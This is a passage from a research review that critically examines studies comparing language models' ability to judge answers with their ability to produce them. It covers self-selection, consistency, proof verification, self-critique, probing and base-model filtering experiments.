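*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring both abilities on the same set of answers. A model answers each question four times at temperature 0.7, a sampling setting that lets the answers differ while keeping them all fairly probable. The production score is that of one answer drawn at random. The model then sees all four answers and picks the one it judges best, and the judging score is that of its pick. If the model picks at random, the gap between the two scores is zero on average.

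They tested 14 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-turbo, on four tasks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. MT-Bench contains open-ended requests, and GPT-4 marks the responses out of 10. The gaps below are in percentage points, except on MT-Bench, where they are in marks.

| Task | Average gap | Models better at choosing | Models better at producing | Largest gap in each direction |
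|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.76 | 7 | 6 | +2.2, −5.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.99 | 8 | 5 | +3.2, −16.9 |
| MT-Bench | −0.06 | 5 | 8 | +0.19, −0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.06 | 8 | 6 | +2.1, −4.7 |

A few models account for the negative averages. The −16.9 on TriviaQA is from LLaMA-2 7B, and without that model the average would be about +0.2. LLaMA-2 7B gave no valid choice on 25.8% of the questions, and Jiang and colleagues scored each of these as if it had picked the worst candidate. When they had it write out its chosen answer instead of a number, its judging score rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, closing more than half of the gap. On GSM8K, the three LLaMA-2 Chat models lower the average, and the other 11 models average +0.3.

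Stronger models tended to do better at choosing relative to producing. LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo chose better than they produced in 14 of their 15 comparisons, though never by more than 2.1 points. The LLaMA-2 Chat models were an exception. On GSM8K, their choosing trailed their producing by 2.8 points at 7 billion parameters and by 5.9 points at 70 billion.

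### Why the gaps are so small

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are "not reliably better" at choosing than at producing, and report that 54 of 56 statistical tests failed to reject this hypothesis. (Fourteen models and four tasks would give 56 tests, but they skipped GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench.) But this was their null hypothesis, which a test assumes is true unless the data contradict it. A test can fail to reject a null hypothesis because it is true, or because the test is too weak to detect that it is false. MT-Bench, for example, has only 160 items. No result of these tests could have supported the hypothesis, and if the researchers had instead assumed that choosing is slightly easier, many of the tests would probably have failed to reject that too.

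The design also leaves very little room for a good judge to do better than a random choice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. On 60 of them all four answers are right, on 30 all four are wrong, and on the other 10 half are right. A randomly drawn answer is right 65% of the time (60 + 5). A perfect judge picks a right answer whenever there is one, so it scores 70%. The largest possible gap is therefore 5 points, and a judge that picks a right answer on three-quarters of the mixed questions gains only 2.5 points.

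In general, when answers are simply right or wrong,

gap = m × (q − r),

where m is the share of questions with mixed candidates, r is the share of right answers among those candidates, and q is how often the model picks a right one. In the example, m is 0.1 and r is 0.5. GPT-4-turbo's answers on GSM8K were right 93.6% of the time, so even a perfect judge could have gained no more than 6.4 points. Its actual gain of 0.7 looks negligible but is at least a tenth of what was available.

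A small m explains why the gaps are small, but not why some are negative, because the sign depends only on whether q exceeds r. A negative gap means the model chose wrong answers more often than a random draw would have.

Good judgement can improve results far more when tasks are harder and attempts more varied. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI systems. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, which is the score a perfect judge would reach by choosing among the attempts.

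### Marking other models' answers

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested models on both answering questions and judging answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and a small open model called Vicuna-13b answered 905 questions from TriviaQA, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then judged the other models' answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, but on average only 80% of its verdicts were right. GPT-3.5 got 79% of its answers and 62% of its verdicts right. PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging, with 66% of its answers and 70% of its verdicts right.

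These averages depend heavily on whose answers a model judged. The table compares each judge with a trivial baseline that always gives the more common verdict. All figures are percentages.

| Answers from | Share correct | Trivial judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | PaLM-2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 88 | 78 | – | 79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 79 | – | 88 | 79 |
| PaLM-2 | 66 | 66 | 77 | 87 | – |
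| Vicuna-13b | 46 | 54 | 33 | 64 | 52 |

A judge that always said "correct" would have scored about 88% on GPT-4's answers, roughly ten points more than either of the two models that judged them. GPT-4 beat such a judge on the answers of all three models it judged. It judged the answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 about as accurately as it answered the questions itself, but it was less accurate on Vicuna's, which brought its average down to 80%.

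The trivial judge's scores are approximate because Oh and colleagues excluded some verdicts. A judge could reply "partially correct" or "I don't know", and the published accuracies leave out every "I don't know" and every "partially correct" that remained after a second query. GPT-4 replied "I don't know" when judging 11.8% of Vicuna's answers. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the ten-point shortfall on GPT-4's answers, because they would have had to remove 45% of those answers, all of them correct, to bring the trivial judge down to 78%.

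The best evidence for the absolute claim in this experiment comes from questions that the judge had answered correctly itself. On those questions, by the paper's counts, GPT-4 accepted 79% of other models' right answers and rejected 80% of their wrong ones. GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of the right answers but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy was about 59%. Both models had already produced the right answer, and a person in that position would only have to compare it with the answer being judged. GPT-4 also did not label about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct.

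Some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as a good answer. Vicuna often added new questions after its answer, and a judge could reasonably mark down such a reply even if the researchers accepted it. The prompt also asked for only the verdict, so the judges had no chance to recall the answer first.

Oh and colleagues also count it as paradoxical when a model gets a question wrong but, as a judge, accepts a correct answer to it. GPT-4 did this in 35 of 45 cases. In some of these, the model may have recognised an answer it couldn't produce, as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. But a tendency to approve answers, whether or not they are correct, would lead to the same verdicts.

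### Agreement between answers and verdicts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. For some tasks, they asked the model to write both right and wrong answers, so that it couldn't score well by always saying "yes". They counted the model as consistent only if it then judged an answer to be right when it had been asked to write a right one, and wrong when it had been asked to write a wrong one. In other tasks, the model had to pick its intended answer from two options in random order. Guessing scores about 50% on both kinds of task.

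GPT-4 was 75.8% consistent on average. It reached 95.3% on trivia and 94.3% on rewriting a text in a given style, but only 62.0% on a puzzle about changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. Its lowest score was 52.0%, on a task that required staying in character while following an instruction that conflicted with the character's beliefs.

Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement. In one example from Li and colleagues, the model is asked to write as a supporter of gun control about the benefits of the right to bear arms. It writes a text arguing for gun rights, then correctly judges that a gun-rights advocate is the more likely author. The text and the judgement count as inconsistent, but the mistake was in the writing. On the equation puzzle, Alpaca-30B (an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA) judged 97% of the proposed equations correctly but produced a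 correct one only 44% of the time. This is the reverse of the absolute claim, and a consistency score alone would not have shown it. A model can also be perfectly consistent while getting both the production and the judgement wrong.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B further on its own output, keeping only the pairs in which answer and verdict agreed. After three rounds, its consistency had risen from 65% to 94%, its average accuracy as a judge from 80% to 88%, and its average production score from 64% to 74%, although the training used no labels showing which answers were right. Because this training still maximised the probability of the next token, the loss doesn't prevent a model's verdicts from matching its answers, provided the training text contains both and they agree. Ordinary text rarely contains such pairs, as the corpus of pupils and bystanders illustrated.

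Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models in 2025. They asked a model to write either an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or something that was not an example. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether the text was an example. In 32% of cases, GPT-4o's judgement contradicted what it had been asked to write. The rate was about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

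Reasoning may not fully explain the low rates, because several models without it also did well. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 4.5% and DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 6.5%, both lower than the 8% of o1-mini, a reasoning model. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. The rate was 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

A harder version of the test gave a different ranking. Each model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, wrote a correct answer and a slightly wrong one (a hard negative) to each, and graded them. On average across all nine models, 31% of the grades did not match the intended correctness of the answer. The figure was 33% for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hard negatives seem to have removed most of the reasoning models' advantage.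 Some of the failures could again be errors in writing the answers, if one that was meant to be wrong turned out right.

### Finding an input that breaks a program

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest differences in favour of production. The researchers collected 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked models for a counterexample to each, meaning a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on about 9% of the programs, but they estimate that it could solve 48.7% of the problems those programs were meant to solve. For DeepSeek-R1, the best result was 8.6%, against an estimated 44.0%.

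The solving figures are estimates because the models never attempted the problems. Sinha and colleagues calculated them from each model's reported contest rating, using the standard formula, which gives a contestant a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating and a 9% chance of solving one rated 400 points higher. Such estimates are reasonable for human contestants, but models may do unusually well or badly on particular kinds of problem.

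The errors in these programs were also unusually hard to detect. Sinha and colleagues gave priority to programs that had passed every test written by the problem setters and failed only when another contestant found a flaw. They also preferred programs by highly rated contestants and discarded those that random inputs could break. A typical program had passed 17 tests before failing. A model that solves half of the problems might catch most ordinary bugs and still do badly on these.

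Finding a counterexample also takes more than judging that a program is wrong. All 324 programs are wrong, so a model that always said "wrong" would get a perfect score if the test required only verdicts. To find a failing input, a model has to work out where the program's logic breaks and then construct a case that reaches that point. A model could correctly suspect a program without finding such an input, just as a reader can find a proof unconvincing without being able to refute the theorem. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of production, and the harder one depends partly on judgement.

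Still, not knowing the right solution doesn't explain the failures. When Sinha and colleagues gave o3-mini a correct program to compare with the wrong one, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, about the same as without the correct program. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have a reasoning model's training, reached 15.1% when it could write a random search and check the results against the correct program. Neither the difficulty of the problem nor the skill of the program's author predicted when models would succeed, although both usually predict whether a model can solve a problem. This suggests that finding flaws is at least partly a separate skill from solving problems. The models are from early 2025, so the percentages are surely out of date.

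### Reasoning models as checkers

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of difficult maths problems whose solutions human experts have marked step by step. When three models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly, except on a few problems.

This is evidence against the absolute claim, but when solutions are poor, the scoring favours judging because a judge can score well by rejecting every step. *Variation in Verification* (2025) addresses this by measuring how often a model recognises correct solutions separately from how often it recognises incorrect ones.

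Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, use balanced accuracy, which also removes the problem. They had six reasoning models judge proofs for Olympiad-level problems. Other models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. On the two benchmarks with graded marks, a proof counted as correct only if it received the full 7 points. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six models were far above chance, but even the best got about one verdict in eight wrong.

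Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. One prompt for strict step-by-step evaluation lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%, mainly because the model started rejecting correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that checking each step in isolation makes a model miss how the rest of the proof justifies that step.

Smaller models did worse than frontier models mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one typical failure, the judge repeated the flawed argument and approved it. In another, the judge noticed that a justification was missing, made one up, and approved the proof because of it, so its ability to produce mathematics interfered with its judgement.

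One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues developed uses this habit. It tells the model to repair the proof first, and then to reject it if the repair was substantial. A mid-sized open model found the annotated error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of 12 such prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. However, rejecting a proof after any unfavourable verdict would reject far too many correct proofs. If each prompt led the model to wrongly reject 10% of correct proofs and these mistakes were independent, 72% of correct proofs would fail. The final method therefore accepts a proof when at least 8 of 12 verdicts are favourable. It raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one benchmark without further training.

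The model therefore already had much of the judgement it seemed to lack, but failed to use it. Hu and Levy found something similar with grammar. Models ranked sentences by probability better than they answered questions about them. Naik and colleagues didn't measure how well their six models write proofs, so their results don't settle whether each model judges better than it produces.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tests 19 newer models on a less familiar form of judging, which is writing a program that checks whether an AI agent has completed a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with a normalised balanced accuracy of 62.1, where 100 is perfect, and the lowest score was 10.6. All 19 models were better at rejecting bad solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting good ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). On tasks where the agent had to bring something into a required state, the models accepted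 an average of 27.7% of good solutions.

These checkers tend to reject correct work, whereas GPT-3.5 approved most wrong trivia answers. The strictness may come from the format as much as from the models, because a program that compares results with one expected outcome will fail anyone who reaches the goal another way. Whatever the cause, the common complaint that models approve too much isn't true of every form of judging.

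### The argument from complexity theory

Many researchers start by expecting checking to be easier than producing, contrary to the absolute claim. They often base this on complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. One example is the problem of giving each point in a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can require trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each connection once.

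*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It describes reasoning as a route through a network whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose links are valid inferences. A solver must find a complete route from the premises to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm each link in a proposed route. If every point has ten outgoing links and the route takes six steps, there are a million possible routes but only six links to check.

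Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that complexity theory explains much about language models. Complexity theory describes how much work an algorithm must do. They argue that if a model's behaviour is closer to approximate retrieval of text it has seen, the complexity of a problem should make little difference. The model's performance would depend instead on how well the training data cover solving and checking, so the argument from the objective would again be relevant.

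Even a model that checks every step can be a poor judge of long solutions. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will accept a correct 20-step solution only 36% of the time, because it rejects the whole solution if it wrongly flags a single step.

Complexity theory also doesn't imply that checking is easy for every task. A counterexample is a short proof that a program is wrong, but there is generally no equally short proof that a program is right. A model judging a program may therefore have to search for a counterexample itself, so the poor results of Sinha and colleagues don't contradict the theory.

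Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions are easy to check. These were the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, colouring small graphs, and planning tasks, including Blocksworld, where the goal is to stack blocks in a given arrangement. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged in a separate query whether it was correct. Any criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds.

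Self-criticism made performance worse in almost all of these domains, partly because GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions. Performance rose substantially when a conventional program checked the solutions instead. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and the researchers repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. GPT-4 could therefore often produce a correct solution within a few attempts without being able to recognise it reliably.

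The drop in performance isn't a direct measure of GPT-4's judgement, though. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability g, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the attempts are independent and continue until the judge accepts one, the accepted answer is right with probability

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b),

which is higher than g whenever a is higher than b. With g = 0.1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, accuracy rises from 10% to 14%. Even a poor judge should therefore help a little. A drop means that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions at least as readily as right ones, that the loop often ran out of rounds, or that its criticisms made the next attempt worse.

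An earlier experiment by the same research group found no drop. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), the model solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems as its own critic, slightly more than without criticism. It solved 88 when a sound checking program was the critic. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the model approving invalid plans when it acted as critic.

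*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) is the most direct reply, and reports that self-criticism does improve planning without any outside checker. Its prompts have the model go through the plan one action at a time, track the state, and check whether each action's preconditions hold, so the model no longer has to judge the whole plan at once. In Blocksworld, for example, the model can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. A conventional checker follows essentially the same procedure. The paper attributes the earlier failures to models' weak self-evaluation at the time. The result rebuts the claim that language models can't usefully criticise their own plans, but it doesn't show that they check plans as easily as complexity theory would suggest, since someone had to spell out the procedure.

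### What decides the sign of the gap

How a model's judgement compares with its production depends heavily on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that having a model check solutions helps more with mathematics and logic than with questions that require factual recall. A model can check a step in a calculation against the rest of the working, but it can't check a date it has never learned. In its experiments on facts, *The Future of Facts* finds that models are reliably better at judging than producing only within a certain range of exposure to a fact in training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also finds that problems that are easy to solve tend to be easy to check, so judging and producing aren't independent.

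Changing the wrong candidates can reverse the result even when the task and the model stay the same. Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with easier wrong answers. For TriviaQA, they used correct answers to unrelated questions, such as the name of a river for a question about an actor. For GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Choosing improved relative to producing for every model they tested on GSM8K, and on TriviaQA models became much better at choosing than at producing.

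A model that judges its own work has to spot mistakes that it found plausible enough to write, and whatever misled it the first time may well mislead it again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that they gain less from checking their own solutions, or those of closely related models, than from checking those of unrelated models. A model can therefore fail a test of judgement on its own answers even if it would judge other people's answers well.

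The results of Jiang and colleagues and of Naik and colleagues both suggest that stronger models are better judges. But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which lowers m, and the ones that remain are presumably harder to spot, which lowers q. This may be why *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that reasoning post-training increases the disadvantage of self-checking, and advises against using strong reasoning models to check their own work. The reward could also be responsible, since reinforcement learning on maths and code usually rewards only the solution. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training that rewards verdicts as well. The model judges whether one of its own solutions is correct and earns a reward if its verdict matches the answer key.

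Reasoning before giving a verdict helps later models more than it helped older ones. The LLaMA-2 Chat models hardly improved when Jiang and colleagues added worked explanations to the examples in their judging prompts. In Naik and colleagues' experiments with later models, every model gave more consistent verdicts on repeated runs when it reasoned for longer. A model with enough room to reason can also solve the problem itself and compare the answers, which turns judging into producing. For a question with one short answer, such a judge will be about as accurate as the model is at answering, so the gap between producing and judging will be close to zero. A proof or an essay has no single answer to compare with, so the judge has to look for flaws in the text it was given.

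## Judgement in models that have only been pretrained

Post-training may explain how well most of the models in the last two sections judged, so base models are a more direct test of what next-token prediction teaches. If it taught no judgement at all, a base model should do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A base model could fail at judgement in several ways. It might lack the information, meaning that nothing inside the network differs between a right step and a wrong one. It might have the information but give poor verdicts when asked. Or it might give good verdicts when asked but never stop halfway through a solution to question what it has just written.

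The argument from the objective is stronger against some of these than others. It rules out a model's having the information only if premise 3 means that some position in the corpus must directly require a judgement. It rules out good verdicts on request if written verdicts are too scarce to learn from. Its firmest prediction is that models will seldom check their work unprompted, because authors normally fix their mistakes before they publish. A finished proof seldom contains a wrong line followed by "no, that doesn't work", so a model that matches the frequencies of text should seldom write such a correction.

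### Error signals after training on correct solutions only

Real corpora contain mistakes and comments on those mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both by training models from scratch on school-style word problems that a program had written and correctly solved. The quantities in each problem depend on one another (the number of backpacks in a film studio might be the number of school bags plus 13), and each solution calculates one quantity per sentence. The models' most common mistake was starting to calculate a quantity before they had calculated the others it depends on.

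The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal state just after the model had named the next quantity, to predict whether that quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, even on problems longer than any in the training data. In the model's wrong solutions, the probe predicted "not ready" at the first mistake about 60% of the time.

The probe's warning is much more informative than a coin flip because the probe rarely labels a quantity "not ready" when it is ready. If it does so 1% of the time, the warning is 60 times as likely at a mistake as at a sound step. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to process many quantities at once before it names one, and can focus on what that one needs only after naming it, when it can no longer take the name back.

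No text in this corpus contains an error, so the model is never directly trained to spot one. But to predict the next sentence of a correct solution, it has to work out which quantities can already be calculated, and the same computation also shows when a step comes too early. This may explain why the model differs from Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, which stopped checking earlier statements when all its training texts were true and checking didn't help it predict anything.

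The signal is missing in the other 40% or so of cases. An earlier *Physics of Language Models* paper (2024) traces the mistakes mainly to internal states that wrongly mark a quantity as ready or as necessary for the answer. A judge that relies on those states will repeat the writer's mistake. The paper also reports that a probe can predict some mistakes before the model writes the first step of its solution.

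The models had a signal that they had made a mistake but didn't act on it. So whenever the probe detected a mistake, Ye and colleagues deleted the sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. False alarms are probably part of the reason. For example, if 10 steps in 1,000 are wrong, a probe that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 6 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

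Changing the training text helped far more. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into the solutions, each followed by a marker that meant "go back". With a 50% chance of a false start at every step, accuracy on the hard problems reached 94%, with the same next-token prediction loss and amount of text. The models did not learn to make mistakes, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. Lightly fine-tuning a model on the same kind of text, after training it only on error-free solutions, produced no significant gain. Models that learned to solve the problems therefore learned to detect errors with almost no extra training, but they needed many examples of correction to learn to fix them.

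This experiment used small models in an artificial world with one main kind of mistake. An essay can have flaws that have little to do with the computation needed to continue it, and the experiment gives no reason to expect an error signal for those flaws.

### Asking base models about their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), is the classic study of asking models to judge answers. It used Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then was given the question again with its answer and had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to "(A)" is called P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and predicting the last word of a passage.

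P(True) is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are correct. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With 20 worked examples of the task, it was reasonably well calibrated, but the examples did much less to improve the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

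Suppose a model gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.49 to every wrong one. It ranks them perfectly, but the numbers are so close to 0.5 that it seems to be guessing. Examples in the prompt could teach it to use the whole scale without giving it any new information about which answers are right. This appears to be roughly what happened, and it suggests that asking a plain question without examples can badly understate what a base model can judge.

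Models judged answers better still when the prompt also included five answers they had sampled for the same question, at least for questions with short answers. This is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems, because a model can favour the most common answer by counting. If "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five and three other presidents appear once each, it can favour Jefferson that way. The benefit was smaller for programs and worked maths solutions, where two attempts seldom match word for word.

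The results also depended on how the models had to give their verdict. The models were well calibrated when they chose among listed options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered their accuracy a lot, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. Besides comparing the other options, the models now had to recognise when all of them were wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that judging improves faster with model size than answering does. Their main evidence is that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and that this difference grew with model size. But the difference can grow even if the model gets no better at judging. For example, a model might accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If it answers 10% of questions correctly, 12.9% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 2.9 points. If it answers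 50% correctly, 57.1% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 7.1 points.

There is still some reason to agree with Kadavath and colleagues. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge, so a large model has a harder task judging its own answers than a small model does. If the large model did equally well at this harder task, it would be the better judge.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter version ranked a trivia question it could answer above one it couldn't about 86% of the time. For predicting the last word of a passage, the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the model's predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt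 included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Because this training updated the whole network, the results show that a base model can quickly learn to make such predictions, but they show less about what pretraining had already taught it.

The trained models probably learned, in large part, which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model gave itself an average 46% chance of answering correctly on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other got right. The other model's corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. Each model therefore had some knowledge of which questions it in particular could answer, but not much.

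Throughout, a "right" answer means one that people accept as right, and the paper says so explicitly.

### Pretraining compute and the gain from filtering

Another way to use a model's verdicts is to throw away the answers it rejects. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this improves the answers of base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one. The judging methods included comparing the model's probabilities for "Correct" and "Incorrect", having the model reason and then give a mark out of 10, and running a knockout tournament between answers.

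In this study, the generation–verification gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering, whereas elsewhere in this report it is the difference between a judging score and a producing score. A positive gain shows only that the judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. That is enough to refute the claim that base models can't judge at all, but not to show that they judge better than they produce.

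The table shows results on the GSM8K maths problems when the model kept only answers it had scored at least 8 out of 10. The relative gain is the improvement on each question divided by the largest possible improvement on that question, averaged over all questions.

| Base model | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
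| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

When the model reasoned before giving its score, nearly all the gains on GSM8K were positive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining doesn't teach models to judge. Song and colleagues write that small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B showed no gain with nearly any method, but their full results show this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B each had a positive gain in seven of eight settings, though it was often tiny.

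The main finding is that the relative gain rises steadily with pretraining compute. The table shows this rise, and the other model families tested with this method show only one clear exception, a dip from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4B and 7B versions of Qwen-1.5. The gain in points shows no clear trend.

Both patterns could arise without any improvement in judging. The judge from the previous example, which accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, produces these gains on a single question:

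| Share of answers that are right (%) | Share right after filtering (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 50 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 80 | 84.2 | 4.2 | 21 |

The relative gain increases as the answers improve, while the gain in points rises and then falls. A larger model's relative gain may therefore be higher partly or entirely because it writes better answers.

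Song and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by keeping the model that wrote the answers fixed and varying the one that judged them. Filtering helped more when the judge had been pretrained with more compute, so judging does seem to improve with pretraining, at least in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models used for this test. With a fixed judge, filtering helped less when a stronger model had written the answers, presumably because its mistakes were harder to find. All of these comparisons are between finished models of different sizes, so they don't show how judging develops during a single training run.

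The gains depended heavily on the task. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, where a checker only has to look for repeated numbers, most models gained nothing from filtering. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, rising from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that training text contains plenty of maths checking but hardly any sudoku checking, so only the largest models can work out how to check sudoku. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, it supports the graded form of premise 3, in which a model is best at judging the kinds of task it has seen judged in its training text. On trivia-style questions the gains were close to zero at every size, perhaps because recalling a fact and checking it rely on the same knowledge. Experiments such as those in *The Future of Facts* test this idea more directly.

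A model's verdicts also depended on how it was asked to judge. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points on GSM8K when its answers were selected by the probability it gave to "Correct", 2.8 when they were selected by the marks it gave with reasoning, and 7.7 when they had to pass both tests. Neither method alone had captured all of the model's ability to judge. The marks were also generous, and 10 out of 10 was the most common mark for every model that Song and colleagues checked.

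### Correcting mistakes after "Wait,"

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at the company Essential AI tracked judgement during pretraining. They tested 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The checkpoints were published by the developers of OLMo-2, an open model, and came from its versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question, some reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait,", and had it continue the text.

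In one condition, stronger models had inserted errors into correct reasoning. In the other, the reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt at a question that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, very early in training, continued with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number." Another wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints corrected at least one error, and how strongly two measures correlated with the logarithm of pretraining compute. A correlation of 1 would mean the points fell exactly on a rising straight line. BBH is a mixed set of reasoning puzzles, the two CRUXEval sets require the model to predict a program's input or output, and GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K.

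| Dataset | Checkpoints, planted errors | Checkpoints, own errors | Accuracy and compute, planted errors | Accuracy and compute, own errors | Naming an error and compute, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CRUXEval, input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CRUXEval, output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
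| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Models showed some correction of planted errors in 231 of 240 pairs of checkpoint and dataset, and of their own errors in 154. The paper highlights an average correlation of 0.76, but this figure covers only planted errors. The average for the models' own errors is about 0.36.

The counts of pairs mean little, because a single corrected answer is enough for a pair to count. The GSM8K set with planted errors has 9,070 items, so a model that ignored the reasoning and wrote a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 could expect to get about nine right. On a yes-or-no puzzle, changing the wrong answer always gives the right one.

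Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of judgement. Shah and colleagues count every right answer as reflection, and call it "implicit" if the model never mentions an error. This includes answers a model reaches by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again, and answers to trivia questions that it remembers. Models get better at solving problems as pretraining goes on, so their accuracy should rise with compute even if their judgement doesn't improve.

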